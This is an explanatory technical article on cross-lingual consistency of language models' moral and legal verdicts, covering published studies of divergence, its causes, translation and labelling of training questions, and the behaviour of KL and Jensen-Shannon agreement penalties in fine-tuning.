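# Training language models to give the same moral and legal verdict in every language: agreement losses and consistency rewards

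## Why verdicts change with the language, and what training can compare

Large language models answer questions in dozens of languages, including normative questions about what is right, permitted or lawful. These questions call for a verdict, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and the same model can give opposite verdicts on the same question in English and Hindi. Researchers have developed several ways to train models to answer more consistently across languages. An agreement loss penalizes a model more as its verdicts in different languages diverge, while a consistency reward gives an answer a higher score when it matches the answers in other languages. Most published results with these methods come from factual questions, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, where agreement is easier to defend than it is on contested moral or legal questions.

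In a hypothetical case, users ask a model whether an employee may break a promise of confidentiality to warn a colleague about an unsafe machine. The model gives the verdict "acceptable" a probability of 0.90 in English, 0.40 in Hindi and 0.35 in Swahili. If it always outputs the more likely verdict, it will output "acceptable" in English and "unacceptable" in Hindi and Swahili. Many people in India work in both English and Hindi, so two employees in the same factory, subject to the same laws, could get opposite advice about the same machine.

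The three versions of the question are parallel prompts, translations that should have the same meaning. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same verdict on all of them.

### How far verdicts diverge

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral questions to 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The questions came from four datasets. The scenarios and human judgments in MoralExceptQA and ETHICS were originally in English, and those in CMoralEval were in Chinese. UniMoral's were collected separately from speakers of each of the six languages. The other three datasets were machine-translated into the languages they lacked. They prompted the models to reason step by step in the language of the question and then to decide, typically whether an action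 was permissible.

On the English-origin questions, the Spanish, Russian and Chinese verdicts were the closest to the English ones, but they still differed on 18, 20 and 21 percent of items, respectively. On the Chinese-origin questions, even the closest pair, Chinese and English, differed on 18 percent.

Farid and colleagues also measured how well the verdicts matched human labels, using weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. English generally scored highest, even where the labels had no connection to English. On UniMoral, with 194 items per language, the average was 0.75 for English, 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. The exception was CMoralEval, where Russian scored highest, at 0.51, and Chinese, the source language, scored no higher than English.

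The Hindi score of 0.32 is worse than guessing, since tossing a coin on a two-way choice scores about 0.5. Two Llama models scored 0.79 and 0.70 in Hindi, close to their English results, while the other eleven scored 0.35 or less, some as little as 0.13. Different moral values would be unlikely to push a model that far below chance. A model can score that low by giving the same answer to everything, or by returning no usable answer, which happened in one Hindi example that Farid and colleagues print. Part of what looks like moral divergence is probably failure at the task.

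In that study, the language of the question and the language of the reasoning always changed together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated them for English and Chinese. It used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and another 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval into the same form. Of the thirteen models tested, nine judged the dilemmas under all four combinations of an English or Chinese story with an instruction to reason in English or Chinese.

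Changing the reasoning language moved the share of verdicts that found the narrator at fault by an average of 7.16 percentage points on the Reddit dilemmas. Changing the story language moved it by 3.46 points. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas the shifts were 6.88 and 3.34 points, so the reasoning language had about twice the effect in both sets. Reasoning in Chinese made verdicts more lenient on average. A rerun of the Reddit dilemmas with Google Translate gave a similar ratio, so a quirk of one translation system probably doesn't explain the difference.

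The factor of two is less reliable than it looks, though. Some models ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story; Ernie, a Chinese model, never followed it on the Chinese-origin set. Among the six models that complied more than 90 percent of the time, the two figures are closer, at about 5.2 and 3.5 points. Chinese rationales were also roughly a quarter as long as English ones, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation. The instruction also told the model that it was a native speaker of the language, which could have led it to adopt a persona as well as a vocabulary.

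A more important qualification for training is that the factor of two describes the overall share of harsh verdicts, not how often individual verdicts change. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, changing the story language flipped 17.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts, while changing the reasoning language flipped only 10.1 percent. Three other models leaned the same way on that set, but on the Reddit dilemmas the two changes flipped similar numbers of verdicts in every model. Because flips toward harshness and flips toward leniency cancel in an average, a method that only equalized the rate of harsh verdicts between two languages could still leave many users with opposite answers to the same question. Training therefore has to compare the verdicts on each question across languages.

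### Four causes of disagreement

Weak language skill is the most obvious cause. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested older Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on reading, knowledge and commonsense questions, and found that the models often could not answer questions in Swahili and Yoruba that they could answer in other languages. They decoded the models' intermediate layers and found that, in most tests, answers were less accurate and less consistent the further a model moved from a shared internal representation, close to English, into one specific to the prompt's language. The study did not test moral questions, but a model that misreads a moral question is likely to misjudge it.

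In a scenario from Farid and colleagues, someone who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because the trainer overworked herself and is taking a break. The model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it rejected the excuse on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her was pointless, which is, if anything, a reason to stop. The Arabic verdict looks like the result of confusion about the question, and it probably doesn't reflect an Arab moral tradition.

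Mistranslation is a different problem, because the model may answer each prompt sensibly while the prompts mean different things. In the running example, a translator might render "promise of confidentiality" with a Hindi phrase for a signed contract, or translate "may" so that the question is about legal permission instead of morality. A probability of 0.40 could then be a fair answer to the Hindi sentence. Farid and colleagues checked their translations by converting the text into sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and plotting ten scenarios from each of several groups. The different language versions of each scenario were close together. This check catches translations that change the subject, but it could easily miss a change in the meaning of "may".

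Fluent translation risks changing a story's setting. Li and colleagues asked for colloquial Chinese with cultural adaptation where appropriate, and one translation kept the moral problem but moved the story to China, replacing YouTube clips with videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform.

Values associated with a language can also shift a verdict, since text in a language reflects the judgments of the people who write in it. Farid and colleagues classified the reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and found that appeals to consequences dominated in five languages, while appeals to duty dominated in Hindi. A model with that tendency would give the employee's promise more weight in Hindi and so assign a lower probability to "acceptable". It is far less certain that such a tendency reflects what Hindi speakers think. Farid and colleagues also compared model decisions on UniMoral with the moral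 values of the human annotators and found no significant association for Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 194 items per language, the test could miss a modest association, but the result gives little support to the idea that a model's verdicts in a language represent its speakers' morals.

The values may also differ less across languages than the verdicts suggest. Li and colleagues estimated how much each moral consideration, such as harm or loyalty, counted toward a harsh verdict. The ranking of considerations stayed much the same across language conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88), but the general level of severity changed. If that holds more widely, much of the disagreement comes from the model's threshold for a harsh verdict, which training can change more easily than the ranking.

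Finally, a model may take the language as a sign of the user's country and tailor its answer to that country. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, which names no country, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. The English answer condemned the deletion as censorship, while the Chinese answer excused it by pointing to how China manages social media. Li and colleagues chose this case for its sharp contrast, so it shows that the inference occurs but not how often.

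Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tried to separate the effect of language from the effect of country. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on topics such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, for users from ten countries. Some prompts named the user's country with a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored how individualist the advice was from 1 to 5. In all three models, naming the country moved the advice toward family and community more than switching the language did, although the baseline for this comparison came only from the United States.

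The cleaner test names the country in every prompt and changes only the language. In the local language, Claude's advice became 0.14 points more group-oriented, Gemini's became 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not change significantly. These are small effects from a small study by one researcher, and the two significant results are at best borderline after correcting for testing three models. They do suggest that a language doesn't shift every model's advice in the same direction. Even when a model guesses the user's country, its advice may not match that country's values. The advice for Japanese users was more group-oriented than Japanese survey answers are.

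Only some of these differences between languages are errors. Misreading Swahili is a mistake by the model, and a bad translation is a fault in the data even if the model behaves perfectly. A difference in values is harder to classify, because it may reflect a local norm that deserves respect or just the text that happened to be in the training data. On a legal question, the model can be right to answer for the user's country, since protection for employees who disclose a danger varies from place to place. But language alone is a poor guide to the country, since Swahili is an official language in both Kenya and Tanzania, and English gives almost no indication of where the user is. An agreement loss measures only the difference between 0.90 and 0.40, so it pushes equally hard to close that gap whatever caused it.

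### The quantities that training compares

The verdict distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible verdicts when asked in one language. For the English version of the running example, it is 0.90 for "acceptable" and 0.10 for "not acceptable". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so if the prompt demands an immediate label, we can read the probability of each label directly and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model reasons first, the verdict depends on the reasoning, so we have to generate many answers and count the verdicts. The choice between these methods matters because of the finding about reasoning language. A model that gives the same verdict in Chinese and English when it must answer at once may give different verdicts after reasoning in each language.

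Distributions also carry information that single verdicts lose. Li and colleagues recorded one answer per question and condition. In such data, a drop in a verdict's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, while a drop from 0.90 to 0.55 does not appear at all.

To train on a difference, one needs a number for it. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution P lies from a distribution Q:

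$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the possible verdicts v. The value is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. With Hindi as P and English as Q, it is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.90) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.10), or about 0.75. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.55, because the value depends on the order. With Swahili as P and English as Q, it is about 0.89, while with Hindi as P and Swahili as Q, it is only about 0.005.

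Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's parameters step by step so as to lower a number called the loss. An agreement objective needs two more things to compute that loss. One is a target, the verdict or verdict distribution toward which training pulls each language; it may come from a single language or from several together. The other is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which shows how far training has moved it. The general form is then:

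$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} D(p_{\ell}, t_{\ell}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here p<sub>ℓ</sub> is the model's verdict distribution in language ℓ, t<sub>ℓ</sub> is the target for that language, and D is a divergence measure, often KL. In the last term, p and p<sub>ref</sub> are the output distributions of the model in training and of the reference model on the same prompts. The weights λ and β set how much agreement and closeness to the reference model count. The task loss covers whatever else the model should learn or keep doing, such as answering questions correctly. Without it, and with a target that moves along with the model, the model can satisfy the agreement term by answering "acceptable" to everything in every language. Some methods drop a term or replace the divergence with a reward, but the same trade-offs remain.

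The weights strongly affect how closely the Hindi verdict matches the English one. Suppose that the English distribution is a fixed target for Hindi, that both divergences are KL with the trained Hindi distribution as P, and that the task loss does not affect this question. If λ and β are equal, the loss is lowest when the Hindi probability of "acceptable" is about 0.71. This flips the verdict but leaves the probability clearly below the English 0.90. If λ is four times as large as β, the Hindi probability rises to about 0.84. It reaches 0.90 only if β is zero, and then nothing in the loss preserves the model's other behaviour.

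### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency compares a model's answers with each other. Accuracy compares them with a reference answer from outside the model. Lim and colleagues keep the two apart for this reason and point out that a model can be consistent while making many mistakes. Imagine 100 questions that have an agreed correct verdict, each with two possible labels, put to a model in English and in Hindi:

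| | Hindi verdict correct | Hindi verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **English verdict correct** | 60 questions: consistent and right | 20 questions: inconsistent |
| **English verdict wrong** | 5 questions: inconsistent | 15 questions: consistent and wrong |

The model is consistent on 75 questions, and it is right on 80 in English and 65 in Hindi. If training copies every English verdict into Hindi, consistency rises to 100 and Hindi accuracy to 80, though the model now gets five questions wrong in both languages that it had answered correctly in Hindi. If training copies the Hindi verdicts into English instead, consistency also rises to 100, but English accuracy falls to 65. The consistency score alone therefore doesn't distinguish these two outcomes.

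Models often make the same mistake in different languages. On a translated knowledge test, Lim and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 3B answered about 48 percent of questions correctly. When it got a question wrong in one language, it gave the same wrong answer in another language 44 percent of the time. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, this would happen only about 17 percent of the time. Agreement between languages is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a model's answers in different languages draw on the same training data and can repeat its mistakes.

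On a knowledge test, the answer key at least reveals the problem. The legal version of the confidentiality question has something like an answer key once you name a jurisdiction, though the key varies by jurisdiction. The moral version has only the judgments of particular people. Farid and colleagues scored their models against a majority of annotators, which measures fit with those annotators. Training that brought Hindi and Swahili up to 0.90 would have made the model consistent, but it would not have helped settle whether the employee may break the promise.

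## Choosing and translating the training questions

An agreement loss trains a model to give the same verdict in every language, even where the verdicts should differ. The people who prepare the training questions therefore have to keep such cases out of the data. They first decide whether a question should have the same verdict in every language. Then they write out the facts and the jurisdiction, translate the question, check the translation, and map the answers in every language to one set of labels. The order matters because even a perfect translation won't add a country that the original question left out.

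### Which questions should have one verdict

A simple test of a training question is whether it leaves out any detail that could change the right answer. If it does, the model has to supply that detail, and may supply a different one in each language.

| Question | Should verdicts match across languages? |
|---|---|
| An employee promised a manager to keep quiet about a faulty machine. A colleague is about to use it and could lose a finger. May the employee warn her? | Yes |
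| I am 16 and bought an online membership without asking my parents. Is the contract valid without their approval? | There is no single verdict until the user names a country |
| The same question, with "I live in Germany" added | Yes |
| Is it rude to arrive half an hour late for dinner? | Only once the question names a place |

The machine dilemma should get the same verdict in every language because translating it from English to Hindi doesn't change the promise, the machine or the danger. If an answer should reflect the moral views of a particular community, such as Hindi speakers, the question can name that community. The language of the question is a poor substitute for this, since Hindi speakers disagree among themselves and many of them also ask questions in English. The shared verdict doesn't have to be confident, and if the dilemma is contested, 0.60 in every language may be a better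 target than 0.90, though even that could erase variation worth keeping.

The membership contract comes from *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a set of legal questions that applies the same facts to the law of China, California and Germany. In China the contract's validity may depend on a guardian's ratification. In California it may stand unless the minor cancels it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent or later approval. A "yes" in English and a "no" in Chinese could therefore both be correct if they refer to different places. Training a model to make those answers agree would give some users another country's law. In every language, the model should instead ask where the user lives or state which country its answer covers.

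Once the question names Germany, the verdicts in German and Turkish should match, because German contract law is the same whichever language the customer uses. The place has to be specific enough for the law in question, which is why CrossLex uses California rather than the United States. Laws also change, so the question may need a date. If the courts are divided, the question has no settled verdict and is better left out or given a label that records the uncertainty.

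The way a team selects legal questions can also hide the inconsistency between languages that it wants to train away. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three language models independently gave the same answer with consistent citations. Two legally trained reviewers then checked the remaining questions. Requiring the models to agree is a sensible way to remove broken questions from a benchmark, but for agreement training it probably also removes many of the hard questions on which a model's verdict changes with the language.

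Etiquette depends on the place, so a question about lateness that names no place should stay out of the training set. "Is it rude to arrive half an hour late for dinner in Mexico City?" can have one verdict, but the model may still get it wrong. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had models predict how people in named societies would rate everyday behaviour. Prompting in the local language reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points. Training that copied the English verdict into the local language could lose this modest gain. CALM, a method based on preference pairs, avoids this problem by using only culture-independent questions.

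### Why the country belongs in the prompt

Models use language as a clue to location. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin Chinese. They had removed all names of countries, laws and agencies from the topics. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

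With no added instructions, the four American models applied Chinese rules in 42.9 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts and 0.4 percent of their answers to English ones. When told to give a single best answer, the seven models together applied US rules to 74.5 percent of the English prompts and Chinese rules to 53.3 percent of the Chinese ones. Every model showed the same tendency. These rates may not apply to ordinary conversations, because the prompts only named a topic and providers may add hidden location settings to their services.

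A short calculation shows what this does to a verdict. If the question names no country, the probability of verdict v in language ℓ is roughly a mixture over the countries c that the model might assume:

$$p(v \mid \ell) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid \ell)\, p(v \mid c)$$

Suppose that, in both English and Chinese, a model gives "valid without approval" a probability of 0.95 under Californian law and 0.05 under Chinese law. An English prompt leads it to assume California with probability 0.80 and China with probability 0.20, so the English verdict is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. A Chinese prompt leads it to assume California with probability 0.10 and China with probability 0.90, which gives 0.14. The whole gap comes from guesses about location. If both prompts name California and the model uses that information, the probability is 0.95 in each language and no gap remains for training to remove.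 An agreement loss on the original question, which names neither place, could instead pull both verdicts to about 0.45, which is wrong under either law.

Wang and Suresh did not test prompts that named a country, so their results don't show whether naming one would fix the problem they found. *The Culture Within* (2026) offers some evidence that it can help, at least on questions about social norms. It compared the internal states of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with and without a country in the prompt, for 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models behaved as if it had named the United States. The further a country's name moved the internal state, the more it improved the answers, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. In Jeripity Venkata's study, too, only small language effects remained once every prompt named the country.

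But naming the country does not ensure that the model applies its law correctly. Yang and colleagues found that models could often select the right set of conclusions for the three jurisdictions and still fail to match each one to its jurisdiction. In the formula, naming the country fixes p(c | ℓ) but leaves any errors in p(v | c).

The name has to appear in every language version. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) provides a simple example, although its prompt is for translating and summarizing documents. The prompt exists in English, French, German and Italian, and each version begins by placing the assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Legal vocabulary also needs care, because a term specific to Chinese law would point to China even in a question about California. Yang and colleagues kept lists of forbidden terms to keep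 such hints out of their neutral descriptions of the facts.

### One country's law in several languages

Swiss courts apply the same federal law in German, French and Italian. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) provides 85,000 cases that the Federal Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2020. The model reads the facts and predicts whether the court approved the request, at least in part, or dismissed it, and these two labels mean the same thing in every language.

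*An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) reports 50,000 cases in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian. These add up to the dataset's total of 85,000, so each case appears in only one language and the cases are not parallel prompts. A model that does better in German than in Italian may have had easier German cases or more German examples to learn from. Testing the effect of language would require translating the facts of each case into the other two languages.

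With those translations, the data could test whether a model changes its verdict when the language changes but the law stays the same. Researchers could also compare the model's verdicts with the court's decisions to see whether agreement training made the model more accurate or only more uniform. The court's decisions are hard to predict. The best of the older models that Niklaus and colleagues tested scored about 68 to 70 percent in German and French, on a measure that weights both outcomes equally, and the written facts may not settle every case. Swiss cases also can't show how a model should handle a moral dispute, or whether it would confuse Swiss law with German law.

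Swiss legislation comes closer to ready-made parallel text. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023) includes 35,700 legislative texts in five languages, and some of them are versions of the same law in different languages. Those versions need no new translation, but they are rules, not questions, so lawyers would have to write cases to go with them.

### Human, machine and self-translation

Careful human translation works well for small sets. A bilingual researcher wrote both versions of Wang and Suresh's 60 topics by hand and checked each pair for equivalence. Agreement training may need thousands of longer questions, and at that scale the low price of machine translation makes it attractive. For *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish for roughly 200 dollars.

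Claude Sonnet also judged about 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts. It found no problems in 94.6 percent, minor ones such as a softened tone in 3.9 percent, and errors in 1.5 percent, including some reversed meanings. A model may miss mistakes in its own translations, although Skórski reports that humans validated the scores. The translations were good enough for his purpose, since classifiers that detect moral themes did almost as well on the Polish text as on the English.

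A translation error rate of 1.5 percent matters more in agreement training because an agreement loss has the most effect on pairs where the model's verdicts differ. Suppose 15 of 1,000 question pairs contain mistranslations that flip the verdict, and the model also disagrees with itself on 18 percent of the correctly translated pairs, the rate that Farid and colleagues found between English and Spanish. The mistranslations are then 1.5 percent of the data but about 8 percent of the disagreements.

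The choice of machine translator can matter too. Farid and colleagues had native speakers compare samples from several systems, including Google Translate, and chose SeamlessM4T because it usually stayed closest to the meaning. Li and colleagues had four systems translate their Reddit dilemmas into Chinese and compared the models' verdicts on two of the versions. Switching both the story and the reasoning from English to Chinese lowered the share of harsh verdicts by 5.6 percentage points with DeepSeek's translations and by 2.6 with Google's. The difference was not statistically significant, but DeepSeek's wording may still have caused part of the larger shift.

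In self-translation, the model being trained translates its own training questions. This is convenient, but it can hide the errors that training should correct. If the model has learned the wrong meaning for a Hindi phrase, it may use the phrase with that meaning when translating a question and interpret it the same way when answering. The English and Hindi verdicts would then agree, but a Hindi speaker who used the phrase correctly would get a different answer.

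In Li and colleagues' study, DeepSeek and Qwen each translated one dataset and later judged it, which allows a rough check of whether models give more stable verdicts on their own translations. Changing the story language flipped 12.2 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts on the stories it had translated, the lowest rate among nine models. Qwen's rate on its own translations was 17.1 percent, tied for third highest. Two models in a study with another purpose are weak evidence, but the results don't suggest that self-translation reliably makes verdicts more stable. Using a separate translation system followed by a bilingual editor seems safer.

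Whoever translates the questions should keep the situation the same and not adapt it to local life. *Geometry of Values* (2026), which trained models on ethical dilemmas, describes its machine translations as linguistic variants and does not claim that they are culturally localized. It also kept all translations of a dilemma together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a model could be tested in Hindi on a dilemma it had trained on in English, which would make its consistency on new questions look better than it is.

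### When a translated word changes force

The force of a moral question depends heavily on small words. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) describes "should" as typical of advice, says "have to" often points to practical constraints, and says "must" can express a strong obligation. A translator who swaps one for another may keep the general sense of necessity but change the strength of the obligation.

Models react strongly to words such as "must" and "ought to". Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, had GPT-4o and human participants score obligation in everyday English sentences from 0 to 5. Adding such an expression raised GPT-4o's average from 0.10 to 4.90, while the human average rose from 1.90 to 3.33. Across several models, everyday sentences were judged to be obligations 86 percent of the time when they contained "must" and 64 percent when they contained "have to". Part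 of this effect is reasonable because "must" normally expresses an obligation, but a translator's choice between two near-synonyms could still change a model's verdict.

A mistranslated word can make it correct for a model to give different verdicts in different languages. For example, suppose a factory's rules are that employees must not repair a machine themselves, and the model has to judge whether it was acceptable under those rules for an employee to tighten a loose guard. A careless German translation might use *müssen nicht*, which resembles "must not" but means "do not have to", instead of *dürfen nicht*. The German rule would then only excuse employees from repairing the machine, rather than forbid them to.

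A model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.15 in English and 0.90 in German has interpreted both versions correctly. With German as P and English as Q, the KL divergence is about 1.40, nearly twice the 0.75 between Hindi and English in the earlier example, so the agreement loss would heavily penalize two correct answers. If English were the target, the model would learn to treat a German sentence that makes a task optional as a ban on it.

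Back-translation can catch this error. A translator who has not seen the original turns the German back into English, and "do not have to" appears where the original had "must not". The check fails if this translator makes the same mistake in reverse and restores "must not", which is less likely if a different person or system did the first translation.

Changes of tone are harder to detect. In one of Li and colleagues' dilemmas, the narrator complains about a sister-in-law who "lives at home". In the Chinese version she "lies flat" at home, a literal translation of a slang expression for giving up on effort, which makes her sound lazier. A back-translation into ordinary English could easily lose this difference. Automatic similarity scores don't reliably help either. Li and colleagues considered "plastic sister" a good Chinese equivalent of "frenemy", but the pair scored only 0.43 out of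 a maximum of 1.

Bilingual reviewers can judge such cases because they see both versions. Two such reviewers checked a random sample of Li and colleagues' translations and found that the meaning and the moral framing were preserved. Checking a random sample helps estimate the quality of the whole set, but it leaves most individual errors in place. For *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), native speakers of five of the six target languages checked machine translations of nine dilemmas, few enough to make examining every word practical. They suggested changes to one or two words per dilemma, which they considered stylistic. The researchers also back-translated the dilemmas.

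For a larger set, it helps to measure how well the reviewers catch errors. *ACES* (2022), a test for automatic measures of translation quality, contains deliberate errors, such as changing a freedom that "could" end into one that "will" end. A team could plant similar errors among its own questions and count how many the reviewers find. It could also have different reviewers answer each language version before they compare the wording, and recheck the translation if their verdicts differ.

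### Mapping answers to shared labels

Two labels, such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable", are the simplest to compare, but they don't cover answers that reject the choice. Li and colleagues accepted only "Y" or "N" and excluded everything else, including refusals and technical failures. This left between 762 and 847 valid verdicts on the 847 Reddit dilemmas, depending on the language condition. If a model declines to choose more often in one language than in another, excluding those answers hides the difference.

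Forcing a choice can also create disagreement. When Wang and Suresh demanded a single best answer, the share of answers that relied on one country's rules rose from 37 to 76 percent in the American models and from 44 to 72 percent in the Chinese ones. A two-label format forces a similar choice, so "it depends" should be its own label for the contract question that names no country. It also helps to separate "it depends on a missing fact" from "reasonable people disagree", because the user can resolve only the first.

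With the extra label, a model can achieve perfect agreement across languages by answering "it depends" to every question. The earlier sorting of questions prevents this, because if a question names Germany and gives all the facts, the task loss can treat "it depends on the country" as a mistake.

A scale from 1 to 5 records how strongly the model approves or disapproves. But KL divergence ignores the order of the points, so a shift from 5 to 4 can raise the loss as much as a shift from 5 to 1. A team that uses a scale needs a distance that takes that order into account.

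Free-text answers are closest to what users see, and they let the model explain the conditions on its verdict. But a person or another model then has to extract the verdict, which adds errors. When a second person labelled 150 of Wang and Suresh's answers by the country each answer assumed, the two annotators agreed on 125. Disagreements that frequent could make a model appear inconsistent even if its answers had the same content in both languages. Free text also lets the language of the reasoning influence the verdict.

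Using numbers or letters for answers avoids most of the extraction problem if their meanings are clear. In Farid and colleagues' prompts, 1 means "clearly morally wrong" in one task and "reasonable" in another. A program that pooled these tasks and compared only the digits would count condemnation and approval as the same verdict.

Option letters are especially convenient because "A" looks the same in an English prompt and a Hindi one, and its probability is easy to read. But if the options always come in the same order, a model can reach perfect agreement by answering "A" every time, whatever the question. Shuffling the options separately in each language and comparing the verdicts the letters stand for would reduce that model's agreement to about 50 percent. A model could still learn to match verdicts only in multiple-choice questions and keep its old answers in ordinary conversation, so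 some of the test questions should ask for free text.

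## Penalizing divergence between verdict distributions

Once answers in every language share the same labels, we can measure the gap between two verdict distributions and train the model to reduce it. In the running example, the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.90 in English and 0.40 in Hindi. Three common ways to measure the gap have noticeably different effects on the model.

### Three measures of one gap

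Write E for the English verdict distribution and H for the Hindi one. The KL divergence from English to Hindi is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(E \,\|\, H) = 0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.40} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.60} \approx 0.730 - 0.179 = 0.551$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The English probabilities weight the terms, so the result is large when Hindi gives little probability to a verdict that English favours.

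The opposite order gives 0.751, the value from the earlier calculation. This order weights each verdict by its Hindi probability, and the divergence comes from the 0.60 probability in Hindi of "not acceptable", a verdict that is unlikely in English. If English is the target, the 0.551 is usually called forward KL and the 0.751 reverse KL.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two languages alike. It compares each distribution with their midpoint M, which is 0.65 for "acceptable" and 0.35 for "not acceptable", and averages the results:

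$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E, H) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(E \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H \,\|\, M) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1676 + 0.1292) \approx 0.148$$

It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693, while both KL divergences can grow without limit.

In training, the gradient of the penalty matters more than its size. With two verdicts, the model's score for a verdict of probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). As the Hindi log-odds of "acceptable" rise with English held fixed, forward KL falls at a rate equal to the difference in probability, 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Reverse KL falls at a rate equal to the difference in log-odds times 0.40 × 0.60, which is 0.62. The table adds a second case, in which the Hindi probability of "acceptable" is only 0.01.

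| Penalty, with English at 0.90 | Hindi at 0.40: value | Hindi at 0.40: push | Hindi at 0.01: value | Hindi at 0.01: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.551 | 0.50 | 3.82 | 0.89 |
| Reverse KL | 0.751 | 0.62 | 2.22 | 0.07 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.148 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

When the Hindi verdict is firmly opposed to the English one, forward KL produces the largest gradient and the other two produce almost none. Forward KL is therefore the best of the three at correcting a confident mistake, but also the riskiest when the data is bad, because a mistranslated question (such as one with *müssen nicht*, "need not", in place of *dürfen nicht*, "must not") produces the same kind of confident disagreement.

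The order also matters when there are more than two labels. Suppose the English answer to a contested question is split evenly between "acceptable" and "reasonable people disagree", while the Hindi answer puts all its probability on "acceptable". Reverse KL is a moderate 0.693, but forward KL is infinite because the Hindi answer gives zero probability to a verdict that has probability one half in English. If the aim is to keep a contested question contested in every language, forward KL is the safer choice.

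### One training step

A training step starts with the model processing the English prompt in one forward pass, which produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The training program keeps only the scores for the labels, say "A" and "B", and matches each label to the verdict it stands for in this prompt. It then converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1, here 0.90 and 0.10. A second forward pass with the same parameters gives 0.40 and 0.60 for the Hindi prompt.

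The program then computes the penalty and works backwards through the model to find the penalty's gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the penalty. With forward KL, the gradient at each Hindi label score is the Hindi probability minus the English one, which is −0.50 for "acceptable" and +0.50 for "not acceptable". The optimizer moves against the gradient, so it raises the Hindi score for "acceptable" and lowers the one for "not acceptable". A step that raised the Hindi log-odds of "acceptable" by 0.1 would raise its probability from 0.40 to about 0.42. Training repeats this over many pairs.

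Unless it is blocked, the gradient also flows through the English pass. Moving the English verdict distribution toward the Hindi one reduces the penalty, so the forward KL gradient pushes the English log-odds down with magnitude 0.23 and the Hindi log-odds up with magnitude 0.50. If both could move freely, they would meet at a probability of about 0.76.

To stop this, the program can treat the English probabilities as constants when it computes the gradient, an operation called stop-gradient. The penalty is still 0.551, but training can now reduce it only by moving the Hindi verdict toward the English one.

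The block doesn't fully protect the English verdict. English and Hindi share the model's parameters, so an update meant for Hindi can also shift the English verdict, and the next step then trains Hindi toward the shifted verdict. To keep English as a fixed target, a team should compute the English probabilities once, from a frozen copy of the model, and save them.

### Why agreement alone is not enough

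A model can satisfy an agreement penalty by giving the same answer to every question. Using saved English verdicts as targets prevents this, because those verdicts differ from question to question. If the languages adjust to each other instead, the penalty itself doesn't prevent it.

The task loss penalizes constant answers. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. On a set of questions with known answers, half of them "acceptable", a model that always answers 0.50 has a loss of 0.693 per question, while a model that gives the correct label 0.80 every time has a loss of only 0.223. This works for a legal question that names its jurisdiction. A contested moral question has no such label, so the task loss discourages constant answers to it only indirectly, through what the model learns from labelled questions.

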